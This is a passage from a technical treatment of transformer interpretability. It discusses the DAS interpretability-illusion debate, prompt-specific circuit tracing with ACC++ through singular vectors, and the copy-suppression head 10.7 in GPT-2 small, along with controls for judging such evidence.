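Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent on the effect of patching it. In an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to IOI, DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names. MLP layers are especially prone to this. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix of an MLP maps 3,072 hidden dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output but may still vary with the prompt.

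In the same study, Makelov and colleagues found a direction that does carry the position signal, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They therefore argue against treating a successful patch as sufficient evidence. They also argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than patches inside an MLP.

### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagree with the label "illusion" and argue that these patches reveal facts about how a network represents information. They also object to the main test for the illusion, which compares patching a direction with patching only the part of it that later layers can read. If the second patch has much less effect, the direction counts as illusory.

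Their counterexample is a network that copies a number $x$. Its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the third coordinate carries the signal. The part of $(0,0,1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When $x$ changes from 1 to 5, patching the whole direction gives an output of 5, but patching only that part gives 1.8. The test would therefore reject a direction that the network uses.

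This calculation depends on the length of the readable part, which is only about 0.45, whereas the patching formula assumes a unit vector. Rescaling the readable part to unit length gives $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along that vector gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling makes the problem worse, but in this example it removes the problem. They are still right about the more general point that a direction a network uses can have a large part that later layers ignore, so having such a part doesn't by itself make a direction illusory.

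They have a stronger objection to the experimental evidence. Patching the directions found in MLP layers changed the answer to the expected name on only 0.0 to 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, the fractional decrease in the logit difference. That measure can be large even if the answer rarely changes. The dispute was at least partly a constructive one, since Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the peer-reviewed version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

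Merullo and colleagues used both measures to argue that their inhibition directions were not illusory. They patched the directions between minimally different IOI prompts and compared the results with figures from the peer-reviewed paper.

| Patch | Decrease in logit difference | Answers changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline reported by Makelov and colleagues | −8% | 0.0% |
| Inhibition directions from the SVD | 97.5% | 35% |
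| Single direction optimised for the task | 111.5% | 45.1% |

A decrease of 100% means that the average logit difference falls to zero. If it starts at 4, a decrease of 97.5% leaves it at 0.1, so it isn't surprising that many answers stay the same. The optimised direction does somewhat better because gradient descent chose it for this purpose, but the directions taken from the weights come impressively close. Wang and colleagues inverted the position signal in the inhibition heads' whole outputs, which produced a decrease of 128% on this measure. Their prompts were different, but the comparison suggests that a few singular directions carry most of the position signal.

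These numbers don't rule out an illusion by themselves, because an illusory direction also has a large effect when patched. Two other facts make an illusion less likely. The inhibition heads matter when researchers patch them whole, unlike the MLP layer in the illusory case. Merullo and colleagues also chose the directions from the weights, whereas DAS searches for the direction with the largest effect, so it will find a dormant pathway if one has a large enough effect.

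Removing a single singular direction can also change the output even when the head as a whole has no effect. Suppose a head writes $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, and later layers read only the second coordinate. If the head's output singular directions are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, its two terms always write equal amounts along them, which cancel in the second coordinate. Removing either term leaves 0.5 or −0.5 there and changes the output.

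### Controls for a single direction

The last example suggests a first control, patching the whole head and, separately, everything in the head except the chosen direction. If the direction has a large effect, the whole head has almost none, and the remainder has an opposite effect, the direction and the remainder are probably cancelling each other. The three effects needn't add up exactly, since later layers are nonlinear and may compensate, but a direction whose effect greatly exceeds that of its head needs an explanation.

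The second control is to repeat the intervention on other directions. The head's other 63 singular directions show whether the chosen one is unusual. Random directions within the head's output subspace show whether the SVD's axes matter or only the subspace does. To remove a random unit vector $r$ from that subspace, one replaces the OV matrix with

$$(I - rr^\top)\,W_{OV}.$$

The comparison must account for how much the head writes along each direction, because removing a large part of the output usually does more damage than removing a small part. One can measure the average size of $r\cdot h$ on the task and compare directions for which it is similar. For swaps, one can instead match directions by the average difference in $r\cdot h$ between the two prompts.

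Testing more directions also makes it more likely that one will show a large effect by chance. If none of the 9,216 OV directions in GPT-2 small had any effect, and the measured effects were normally distributed noise, about 12 would still be more than three standard deviations above the average. A researcher who tests all of them and reports the largest effect therefore needs a higher threshold than one who tests a single direction predicted from the weights. Choosing a direction by its composition score before running the model helps because it reduces the number of tests.

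Third, the intervention should keep $c_k$ within the range recorded on ordinary prompts. The weights also limit its magnitude to about 27.7 times the singular value (with layer normalisation folded in). Writing −1000 along direction 8.3.0 would therefore require a singular value of at least 36. The largest that Ahmad and colleagues list among their gender and number directions is 22.07, so the head could probably never produce a change of −1000. Keeping each $c_k$ within its own range isn't always enough, since two individually normal values may never occur together.

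Finally, a direction selected on one set of prompts needs testing on another. This matters most for learned masks and DAS, which can fit incidental features of the training prompts. A random held-out set is a weak test if all the prompts come from the same sentence templates, because the circuit can change with the template. Prompts with new wording are a better test, and a different task that should need the same signal is better still.

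Merullo and colleagues ran such a test with a "laundry list" task, in which the prompt lists several objects to buy, then mentions all but one of them again, and the model has to name the missing one. They varied the amounts written along three inhibition directions, each from −100 to 100, and recorded the object that head 9.9 attended to most. Different regions of this three-dimensional space corresponded to different positions in the list, but the regions became small and fragmented when the list reached around nine or ten objects.

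Setting the three amounts to suit the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The gain shows that directions identified in the IOI circuit also control which item the model retrieves from a longer list, in sentences quite unlike the IOI templates. It doesn't show that the model could have worked out the correct position, because the researchers had to supply it.

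## Tracing circuits through singular vectors

When Merullo and colleagues tested singular directions in GPT-2 small, they already knew which heads to examine, because Wang and colleagues had found the IOI circuit by patching. Attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella presented at NeurIPS 2025, finds a circuit for a single prompt without needing a known one. It runs the model once on that prompt and works backwards from the answer. At each head, it uses the singular vectors of the QK matrix to find which earlier components made the head attend where it did.

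ACC looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, that a head needed in order to attend from one token to another. If those components had written nothing in that subspace, the head would not have attended there. A signal is what a component writes in the subspace. ACC grew out of Franco and Crovella's 2024 work on sparse attention decomposition, which traced only the connections between heads. ACC's successor, ACC++, selects signals differently and finds smaller circuits. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026), a preprint of the ACC++ paper, applies ACC++ to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

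### Splitting a head's input into signals

Take name-mover head 9.9 at END, where it attends to "Mary". The residual stream it reads there is a sum of what the earlier components wrote:

$$x_i = \sum_c o_{c,i},$$

where $c$ runs over the embeddings and all the heads and MLPs in earlier layers. Combining this sum with the SVD of the QK matrix splits the attention score into many small pieces:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_c\sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(o_{c,i}\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

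For each component $c$ and singular direction $k$, the part of $c$'s output that lies along $u_k$ is a candidate signal. The layers before head 9.9 contain 117 heads and MLPs, so with the embeddings there are about 7,500 candidates. The formula also covers models with biases and rotary encoding, once both are folded into the token vectors.

These candidates are on the query side. ACC++ searches the key side separately, splitting the attended tokens into components and projecting each component's output onto the key directions $v_k$. To remove a key-side candidate, it removes what the component wrote along $v_k$ at every token the head could attend to, not just at "Mary". If a component writes the same amount along $v_k$ at every token, removing it correctly changes nothing, because the softmax cancels equal contributions to all the scores.

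### Ranking the candidates

Each candidate contributes a list of numbers $c_1,\dots,c_n$, one for each of the $n$ tokens the head can attend to. The lists from all the candidates add up to the head's attention scores. Working out how much each candidate contributes to the attention weights is harder, because the softmax makes the effect of each contribution depend on all the others.

The original ACC avoids the problem by replacing attention with relative attention, which is linear in the scores. It then collects the largest contributions until they add up to the total. ACC++ keeps the softmax and uses integrated gradients, the technique that EAP-IG applies to a whole model. It multiplies all the scores by a factor $t$ and raises $t$ from 0, where the head attends to every token equally, to 1, where the scores have their real values. Along the way it adds up each candidate's effect on the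 attention to token $j$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(c_j - \sum_l p_l(t)\,c_l\Big)\,dt,$$

where $p_l(t)$ is the attention to token $l$ when the factor is $t$. The bracket measures how much the candidate raises the score of token $j$ compared with its average effect on all tokens, weighted by how much attention they get. A candidate that adds the same amount to every score gets no credit. The credits of all the candidates add up to $A_{ij} - 1/n$, the attention that token $j$ gets beyond an equal share.

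An example with three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", shows why the choice of measure matters. One candidate adds 2 to the score of "Mary" and another subtracts 4 from the score of "the". The scores are then 2, 0 and −4, so "Mary" gets 88% of the attention.

| Candidate | Contribution to relative attention | Integrated gradients | Attention to "Mary" without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "Mary" by 2 | 2 | 0.39 | 50% |
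| Lowers "the" by 4 | 2 | 0.15 | 79% |

Relative attention gives the two candidates equal credit, although removing the first does much more damage. Reducing attention to "the" has little effect because "the" would have received little attention anyway. Integrated gradients correctly rank the first candidate higher.

### Removing signals and moving upstream

ACC++ removes candidates in order of credit, highest first, and recalculates the attention after each removal. It stops when the attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold of $2.5/n$, two and a half times an equal share. In the example the threshold is 83%, so ACC++ stops after removing the first candidate. ACC would keep both, because the total relative attention is 4 and each candidate contributes only 2.

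The credits stay fixed throughout. Franco and colleagues also tried recalculating the credits after each removal, but this gave poorer circuits. Removing candidates in a fixed order usually gives a small set but doesn't guarantee the smallest one.

To build a circuit, the method starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer. For each attention head among these, it finds the signals that made the head attend where it did and draws an edge to the head from each component that wrote one. It then repeats the search on the heads that wrote those signals, until it reaches components with no attention to explain, such as the embeddings. The method takes all its measurements from one forward pass, so it doesn't need a corrupted prompt or an ablation that other components could compensate for.

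### Size and overlap with known circuits

Franco and colleagues compared the two methods on IOI, the greater-than task and the gender pronoun task. On all three, the ACC++ circuits had fewer nodes and edges on average. A head appears as a separate node for each pair of tokens it connects, so these node counts aren't comparable with the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

Most ACC++ signals use just one singular direction, so an edge can be described quite specifically, for example as "head 8.6 made head 9.9 attend to this name by writing along this query direction".

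Some of the reduction in size probably comes from ACC++ being allowed to stop earlier. ACC has to remove enough to bring relative attention down to zero, where the head gives the token no more than an equal share of its attention, $1/n$. ACC++ can stop at two and a half times that share. Running ACC++ with a threshold of $1/n$ would show how much of the improvement comes from its better ranking.

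The evaluation also compared each traced circuit with the first published circuit for the same task and model, measuring precision (the share of the traced circuit that also appears in the published one) and recall (the share of the published circuit that the trace recovers). ACC++ did about as well as ACC on these measures, even though its circuits are smaller, and both methods were comparable to patching-based methods such as EAP.

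This agreement is reassuring because the published circuits come from interventions, which ACC++ doesn't use. But those circuits are averages over many prompts, and at least the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small leaves out routes that the model can use. So a head that matters on only some prompts could count as an error in this comparison even if the trace is right.

### What an average over prompts hides

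Since ACC++ traces each prompt separately, it can show whether a model solves the same task in the same way every time. Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, with 100 prompts per template for each of the two name orders. They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard index.

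In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped mainly by whether the indirect object or the subject came first. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the sentence. In Gemma-2 2B, they grouped only weakly by the order of the names, and varied nearly as much within a template as across the whole dataset.

The groups were clearest when the comparison included singular directions, and weaker when it used only the heads and MLPs or only the edges. Two prompts can therefore use many of the same heads while those heads communicate along different directions. Some differences between circuits must come from signals near the threshold, which could be included for one prompt and left out for the next, but such chance differences wouldn't line up with the order of the names.

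Name-mover head 9.9 is the clearest example. Franco and colleagues took one prompt from each of the two groups in GPT-2 small, choosing the one whose circuit was closest to the others on average. Head 9.9 attends to the right name on both prompts, but when they summed the signals it receives on each, the two query-side sums had a negative cosine similarity and the two key-side sums had a similarity near zero. Head 5.9, by contrast, received almost the same signals on both prompts.

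A language model then labeled the signals. On the prompt with the subject first, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal to "Kelly" labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at END, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. On the prompt with the indirect object first, where the correct name isn't the second item, heads 0.9, 0.11 and 1.9 supply more general signals about the name's place in the sentence structure, and head 8.6 writes a different signal to match.

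The model may well use both a reversible position signal and some directions specific to each order. Merullo and colleagues found that the sign of the signal along direction 8.10.1 determines whether head 9.9 avoids the first name or the second, and a reversed sign would explain the negative similarity on the query side. But if both sides only changed sign, the key-side similarity should be negative too, and it isn't. A change of sign alone also wouldn't separate the two groups, because the grouping records only which singular directions the signals use, not their signs.

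However, the other prompt in the comparison of head 9.9 was "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", which differs from the first in wording as well as in the order of the names. The groups suggest that order matters more in GPT-2 small, but swapping the names in the same sentence would be a cleaner test of what changes at this head.

In Pythia-160M, the traces suggest why a circuit can depend on a prompt's wording. Head 4.5 responds to repeated names. In a template with "commuting to the station", the word "to" also occurs twice, and head 4.5 responds to that repetition too. Its output then passes through head 6.5 to later heads. The template with "working at the store" has only one "to", so its circuit lacks this branch. Averaging over templates would show a moderate effect for head 4.5 and might hide its additional role in some sentences.

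Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. They traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in Gemma-2 2B and a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits used mostly the same heads and MLPs in every language, but they grouped by language when the comparison included singular directions. In Gemma-2 2B, languages with more similar syntax also had more similar circuits. This correlation is based on only six pairs of languages, three of which include English, so it may mostly reflect how English differs from the other three.

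### Causing attention and causing the answer

Franco and Crovella claim that their signals have "a provable causal relationship to attention patterns". This is a reasonable description for a single head, because the attention scores are an exact sum of the candidates' contributions. One can subtract some contributions and reapply the softmax to find where the head would have attended. This calculation ignores the slight change in layer normalisation's scaling factor that would occur if the signals were really missing.

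The calculation concerns one head's attention, with the rest of the model unchanged, so it doesn't show that the answer depends on that attention. If removing a signal from head 8.6 would stop head 9.9 attending to "Mary", then the signal caused that attention, but its effect on the answer could still be small. Removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensate.

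The same gap exists between neighbouring edges of a circuit. If a head stops attending to one token, it attends more to others and may read much the same information there, so the next head might receive nearly the same signal. A path of several edges is therefore a series of separate claims about attention, and one has to run the model to find out whether breaking the first edge affects the last.

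The counterfactual also applies to the removed signals as a set, not to each one individually. Suppose three signals each add 2 points to the attention score of "Mary" relative to the only other token, so that together they give "Mary" 99.8% of the attention. Removing all three lowers this to 50%, but removing any one leaves it at 98.2%, so the head doesn't need any particular one of them to attend to "Mary".

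Removing a signal in this way is a zero ablation along one direction, so ACC++ can count a signal as a cause even if it is the same on every prompt. For example, a signal that marks "Mary" as a proper noun helps head 9.9 attend to a name rather than to "store". The signal presumably marks "John" too, and if so, it can't explain why the head attends more to "Mary" than to "John". Patching between two IOI prompts would not detect such a signal, because swapping the names doesn't change it.

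Signals that stay constant across prompts can still be worth finding. Franco and Crovella report "control signals" that make heads attend to an attention sink. Heads commonly attend to the first token when they have no useful information to move. Comparing two prompts could easily miss this mechanism if it works the same way on both.

Franco and colleagues tested how the traced signals affect the answer by removing or amplifying them while the models ran on IOI. Performance changed substantially, while doing the same to random signals had a much weaker effect. Later components were free to respond to these changes, so the experiment connects the signals to the model's behaviour, which the attention calculation alone does not. It supports the claim that the traced signals matter for IOI, but not that every edge in a circuit does, or that the circuit includes everything the model needs. Testing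 completeness would mean keeping only the traced signals, ablating everything else, and checking whether the model still gives the right name.

The comparison with random signals is stronger evidence if the random signals match the traced ones in size and lie along directions that the same heads read.

The residual stream vectors before and after the interventions had a cosine similarity near 1 and almost the same length. Franco and colleagues take this as evidence that the effects don't come from pushing the model into an abnormal state. But these measures are insensitive to a change along one direction. If a vector of length 100 changes by 10 along a perpendicular direction, the cosine similarity is still 0.995. If the stream normally varies by only 2 along that direction, the change is five times the usual variation. Comparing the change along each edited direction with that direction's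 normal range would be more informative.

### The threshold and the missing paths

The threshold determines which attention values to explain and when to stop searching for their causes. Franco and colleagues chose it by multiplying each attention value by $n$ and plotting the distribution. In all three models, the curve bent at around 2.5, which separated nearly uniform attention from concentrated attention. They used 1.5 for the multilingual prompts and say the threshold's effect in other settings is unclear.

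The rule seems reasonable for short prompts. With 15 tokens to attend to, the threshold is about 17%. With 1,000 tokens it is 0.25%, so a head could qualify by giving a token so little attention that it moves almost no information. At the first two positions in a text, the threshold is above 100%, so no attention there can count. A circuit for a long document could therefore contain many unimportant edges unless the threshold also takes into account how much the head writes.

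A more basic limit is that ACC++ explains where a head attends but doesn't trace what the head reads through its OV matrix. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token heads affect the inhibition heads mainly through the inhibition heads' values. ACC++ can find a duplicate-token head whose output also influences where an inhibition head attends, but it doesn't trace the content that the inhibition head then copies to END.

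ACC++ also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs. An MLP can appear in a circuit as the source of a signal, but the circuit doesn't show which of the MLP's inputs produced it. On one GPT-2 small prompt, five MLPs write a "proper noun" signal to the indirect object. The circuit shows that later heads use this signal, but not how the MLPs recognise a proper noun.

This matters more for factual questions. Franco and colleagues traced Gemma-2 2B on "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". They found that a signal from MLP 17 makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and the head then writes "Austin" at the last position. Searching for the causes of attention can explain why the head attends to "Dallas", but the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin may depend on MLPs and OV matrices that this search doesn't trace.

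### How far to trust the labels

To label signals automatically, Franco and colleagues paired each one with the direction on the other side of the QK matrix that it matches most strongly. For a unit-length query-side signal $p$, this partner is $W_{QK}^\top p$ scaled to unit length. If the signal uses a single query direction $u_k$, the partner is the key direction $v_k$. They then searched general text for the token pairs whose components along the two directions had the largest product.

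A language model wrote a short description of each signal from its top 40 examples. A second language model was given the description, 20 of those examples and 20 random ones, and judged whether the marked tokens in each example fit the description. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted the top examples significantly more often than the random ones, after correcting for multiple tests.

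| Model | Signals processed | Judged interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and earlier work on sparse autoencoder features reported a median of 0.76. The signals in GPT-2 small come fairly close to that median, which is impressive because nobody trained the singular vectors to be interpretable. In Gemma-2 2B, more than two-thirds of the signals failed the test.

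The test is also lenient. If the judge accepts 17 of the 20 top examples and 8 of the 20 random ones, which matches the median recall and precision in GPT-2 small, the difference is significant (p ≈ 0.004). A label can therefore pass while fitting 40% of random examples, as a vague one like "structural token" might. Franco and colleagues say that the criterion separates signal from noise but doesn't fully measure how good a description is.

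The product used to find examples is the same whether both components are positive or both are negative, so the top examples can mix two unrelated patterns. It also favours direct evidence for attending to a token, so a signal that works mainly by drawing attention away from competing tokens may get a misleading label. This can happen even though ACC++ accounts for that competition when it selects the signal.

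The labels for head 9.9 came from a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, which Franco and colleagues used for a few detailed case studies to get the best descriptions they could. The 63% figure therefore doesn't measure the reliability of the labels in the account of Jack and Kelly. Another language model, Claude, helped reduce the traced circuits to readable diagrams. The top examples for the "second item" signal include variables numbered 2 in computer code and the second of two related proteins, which fits the label well. A direct test would be to remove that signal and check whether head 9.9 stops preferring the second name, both in IOI prompts and in new sentences with parallel pairs.

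## Combining the two kinds of evidence on one head

The claim that a head copies names is usually based on one kind of evidence, either a pattern in the weights or a drop in performance after an ablation. The other kind is then a natural way to test the claim, provided the claim is specific enough that the result could contradict it.

### An order of work

For a claim of the form "this head does X", the following order makes each step easier to interpret:

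1. **Say which question the claim answers.** "Head 9.9 copies names" can mean that it is able to, that it does so on a particular text, or that the model's answers depend on it.
2. **Predict from the weights.** Before running the model, write down what the head should attend to, what it should write and with which sign, and for which tokens the prediction should fail.
3. **Check use on data.** Record where the head attends on ordinary text and how much it writes along the predicted directions, which the covariance-weighted spectrum summarises.
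4. **Intervene on the head.** Replace its whole output with values from other prompts, and compare the result with the head's direct effect on the logits in case self-repair hides part of the loss.
5. **Intervene on the direction.** Change only the part of the output or query that the weights picked out, then everything except that part, with other directions as controls.
6. **Test on new prompts.** Choose prompts on which the claim and its closest rival predict different results.

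The prediction comes before the interventions because it is easy to find a singular direction that fits a known result. Testing the whole head comes before testing the direction because a large effect from one direction means little if the whole head has no effect. Step 3 takes little work and can make the remaining steps unnecessary. If the head never attends to names in some kind of text, there is no point in testing whether it copies names there.

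### What the steps cost

Decomposing weights takes little compute. One SVD in GPT-2 small takes roughly 40 million arithmetic operations if one works with the small 64-by-64 matrix, so decomposing the QK and OV matrices of all 144 heads takes about 12 billion. This is about as much compute as two or three forward passes on a 20-token prompt, which take about 5 billion operations each, and the same spectra can be reused for each new behaviour. Expanding a matrix into a table of token pairs takes more compute, equal to about 65 such passes per table.

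Interventions require much more computation. Patching each head on 500 prompts takes 72,000 runs, and researchers have to repeat them for each new behaviour or sentence template. Testing each of the 9,216 OV directions on the same prompts would take 4.6 million runs. If a researcher first uses the weights to choose one direction, testing it along with the head's other 63 directions as controls takes only 32,000 runs.

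Ferrando and Voita report that an automated search by patching on IOI took 8 minutes on one GPU for 50 examples, while their own single-pass method took 5 seconds. They took the first figure from another paper, so the hardware may differ, and neither method decomposes weights. But the gap shows how much time the repeated runs in patching take.

For a model as small as GPT-2 small, the researcher's time is probably a bigger constraint than compute. The two matrices of one head have 128 singular terms in total, and many have no obvious label. A patching experiment gives one number per head, which makes it much easier to decide where to look next.

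### Head 10.7 and its weights

*Copy Suppression* makes the unusually broad claim that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does mainly one thing on all kinds of text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and head 10.7 suppresses it, so "war" becomes the top prediction. According to the paper, the head's role as a negative name mover on IOI is another case of this behavior.

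The idea came from the head's behaviour on general text rather than on a designed task. The researchers mean-ablated the head on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data, and sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, the head attended strongly to a token that the model was already predicting and lowered that token's logit.

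They then turned to the weights, using tables of token pairs, not an SVD:

$$M_{OV} = W_U\,W_{OV}\,E', \qquad M_{QK} = W_U\,W_{QK}\,E'.$$

Here $E'$ contains the output of GPT-2's first MLP for each token. It replaces the ordinary embedding because later layers seem to identify tokens mainly from this output. Deleting the ordinary embedding from the stream after the first MLP lowered the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

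According to $M_{OV}$, for 84.70% of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its own logit one of the ten that fall most. The exceptions were often function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

A token's effect on its own logit lies on the diagonal of $M_{OV}$, so a head like this should have a negative copying score. Searching for similar heads with this score takes little compute. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the same project, that they kept finding heads with mostly negative OV eigenvalues in Llama models. None fitted copy suppression as cleanly as head 10.7, so a negative score can identify candidates but isn't enough to determine what they do.

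For $M_{QK}$, the query contains only the unembedding vector of one token, as if the model were predicting only that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head gave its highest score to the same token on the key side. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head might just be matching similar vectors. To check this, the researchers replaced the query with the token's entry in $E'$, which represents a token that is present rather than predicted. The match became much weaker. Duplicate-token head 3.0, which matches identical tokens, showed the opposite pattern.

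### Keeping only the proposed mechanism

These tests show that the head can suppress copies, but not how much of its actual effect comes from doing so. An ordinary ablation wouldn't show this either, because it removes everything the head does. The researchers therefore designed an ablation that keeps only copy suppression.

The ablation has two parts. The OV part keeps only the component of what the head writes from each attended token that lies along that token's unembedding vector, and only if that component is negative. The QK part keeps what the head writes from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and replaces what it writes from the other tokens with averages. In the "love and war" example, the ablated head can do little except lower the logit of "love".

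To score the result, they compared the altered predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, averaged over OpenWebText:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}.$$

$D_{\text{kept}}$ is the divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect on the logits.

| What remains of head 10.7 | Measure | Effect explained |
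|---|---|---|
| OV part of the mechanism only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| QK part of the mechanism only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both parts | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both parts | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both parts | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted token's direction, OV unchanged | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and a learned correction for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

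The 76.9% figure is a share of head 10.7's direct effect, which accounts for most of the head's influence on the loss. It excludes the head's effects through later components, including head 11.10, which also suppresses copies and partly compensates when 10.7 is removed.

Much of the gap between the 45% and the 76.9% may come from the different units. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. An ablation that changed the logits half as much as mean ablation does would therefore explain about 75% of the effect by KL divergence but only about 50% by absolute change in loss. On this reading, the unexplained part of the head's output is nearly half as large as the whole.

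Another cause, according to the researchers, is that KL divergence barely changes when the probability of an unlikely token changes. If the correct token's probability falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, the loss rises by 0.69 while the divergence is only about 0.0002. The 82% for net loss has a different weakness. Head 10.7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, and errors in opposite directions cancel in a net figure.

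The score also needs a baseline. Under the same kinds of ablation, many other heads in layers 9 to 11 scored above 50%, although 10.7 scored highest. A score of 50% would therefore be weak evidence that a head suppresses copies. The margin by which 76.9% exceeds the scores of comparable heads is more informative than the figure itself.

Another risk is fitting the ablation to the data. McDougall and colleagues looked for cases that seemed to be copy suppression but that the ablation missed, and then adjusted the ablation. They learned, for example, that the head suppresses related forms of a word, such as "prison" after "prisons", more than the similarity of their embeddings would suggest. The ablation has so few adjustable settings that its fit to OpenWebText is unlikely to be accidental, but a final score on text that nobody had examined would be more convincing.

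### What the head responds to

The QK part of the ablation keeps the head's real attention weights and only filters the tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the top 5% is still 50 tokens. The score of 95.2% therefore shows that the head's effect comes from tokens the model is predicting, but not that the prediction causes the head to attend to them.

To test that, the researchers recomputed the attention to each token using only the component of the query's residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. This intervention on the direction picked out by the weight analysis preserved just 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and learning a scale and offset for every token raised this to 61%. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head had attended mainly to a capitalised word. The researchers think their projection failed to capture copy suppression in these cases, though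 the head could also be responding to a separate signal that marks names.

On IOI, head 10.7's attention to the names depends on the name movers' output. When the researchers replaced the name movers' input to it with values from another set of prompts, it attended to the two names almost equally. But slightly more of its extra attention to "Mary" came from the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the unembedding vector of "Mary" than from the part along it. The researchers did not know what the perpendicular part represents.

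McDougall and colleagues say they long believed the unembedding vector was the head's main query input, because every experiment they had run suggested it. The weight test probably encouraged this belief, because it gave the head a query made only of the unembedding vector. That test could show that the head responds to the vector, but only the intervention on the query could show whether the vector dominates the queries the head receives in practice.

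A comparable test of a single singular direction would not be very informative for this head, because suppressing tens of thousands of different tokens probably takes many directions, and removing one might do little. A better test would keep a growing number of singular terms, ordered by how much the head writes along them, and measure how quickly the suppression returns.

### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

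A claim about all text should also hold on prompts that weren't used to form it. *Copy Suppression* includes one such test on repeated sequences of random tokens. Of all the heads in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 most strongly lowered the logit of the token that induction heads copy. Random tokens have no names or grammar, so a role specific to IOI can't explain this result.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim against a rival explanation. Ortu and colleagues had studied prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 usually repeats the false answer, and strengthening heads 10.7 and 11.10 makes it give the true one more often. Ortu and colleagues took this to mean that the heads suppress false statements. Copy suppression predicts the same result, because the false answer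 is also the one the model is about to copy.

Campregher and colleagues first repeated the experiment by multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by different factors. At normal strength, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts. It did so on 5,032 with a factor of 5 and on 65 with a factor of 0, which removes the attention. Strengthening randomly chosen heads from the same layers had little effect at moderate factors. A factor of 5 also increased the number of true answers in all nine combinations of sentence patterns they tried.

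They then made the opening statement true. Strengthening the heads should now do no harm if they suppress only falsehoods, but it should suppress the right answer if they suppress copying in general. GPT-2's share of right answers fell below 90% when the heads were strengthened by a factor of 5, and below 70% at a factor of 10. This result supports the claim in *Copy Suppression* that the heads act against copying in general.

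The agreement has limits. The experiment strengthened two heads together, so it doesn't show what head 10.7 does alone. Multiplying an attention weight of 0.3 by 10 gives 3, but softmax weights can't exceed 1, so some of the drop at the higher factor could come from general damage to the model. The random-head control used the prompts with false statements, and repeating it on the prompts with true statements would help rule out such damage.

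The effect is much smaller at natural strength than under amplification. Removing the attention makes a difference of 3.5 percentage points on the original prompts, and up to 17 points when the two sentences have different structures.

Strengthening the heads doesn't make GPT-2 better at recalling facts. It suppresses the false answer, which mostly helps when the true answer is already in the prompt. In 62% of the prompts, the subject contained the true answer, as in a question about who makes the BMW 3 Series. With the heads strengthened by a factor of 10, GPT-2 was right on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. On the others, it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time.

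Campregher and colleagues also used OV singular vectors, but for heads in Pythia-6.9B, so their results are not direct evidence about head 10.7. The token lists for head 20.18 were about places and languages, and the head mattered most for questions with that kind of answer. Head 21.7 mattered mainly for questions about organisations, yet its tokens concerned food, clothing and hobbies. This mismatch is a good reason to treat such lists as hypotheses.

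### When the evidence agrees and when it doesn't

A spectral sign is a feature that the head's weights should have if the claim about the head is true, such as a negative copying score or a term that reads and writes names. The table lists the four combinations of whether the head has such a sign and whether it has a causal effect on the chosen behaviour.

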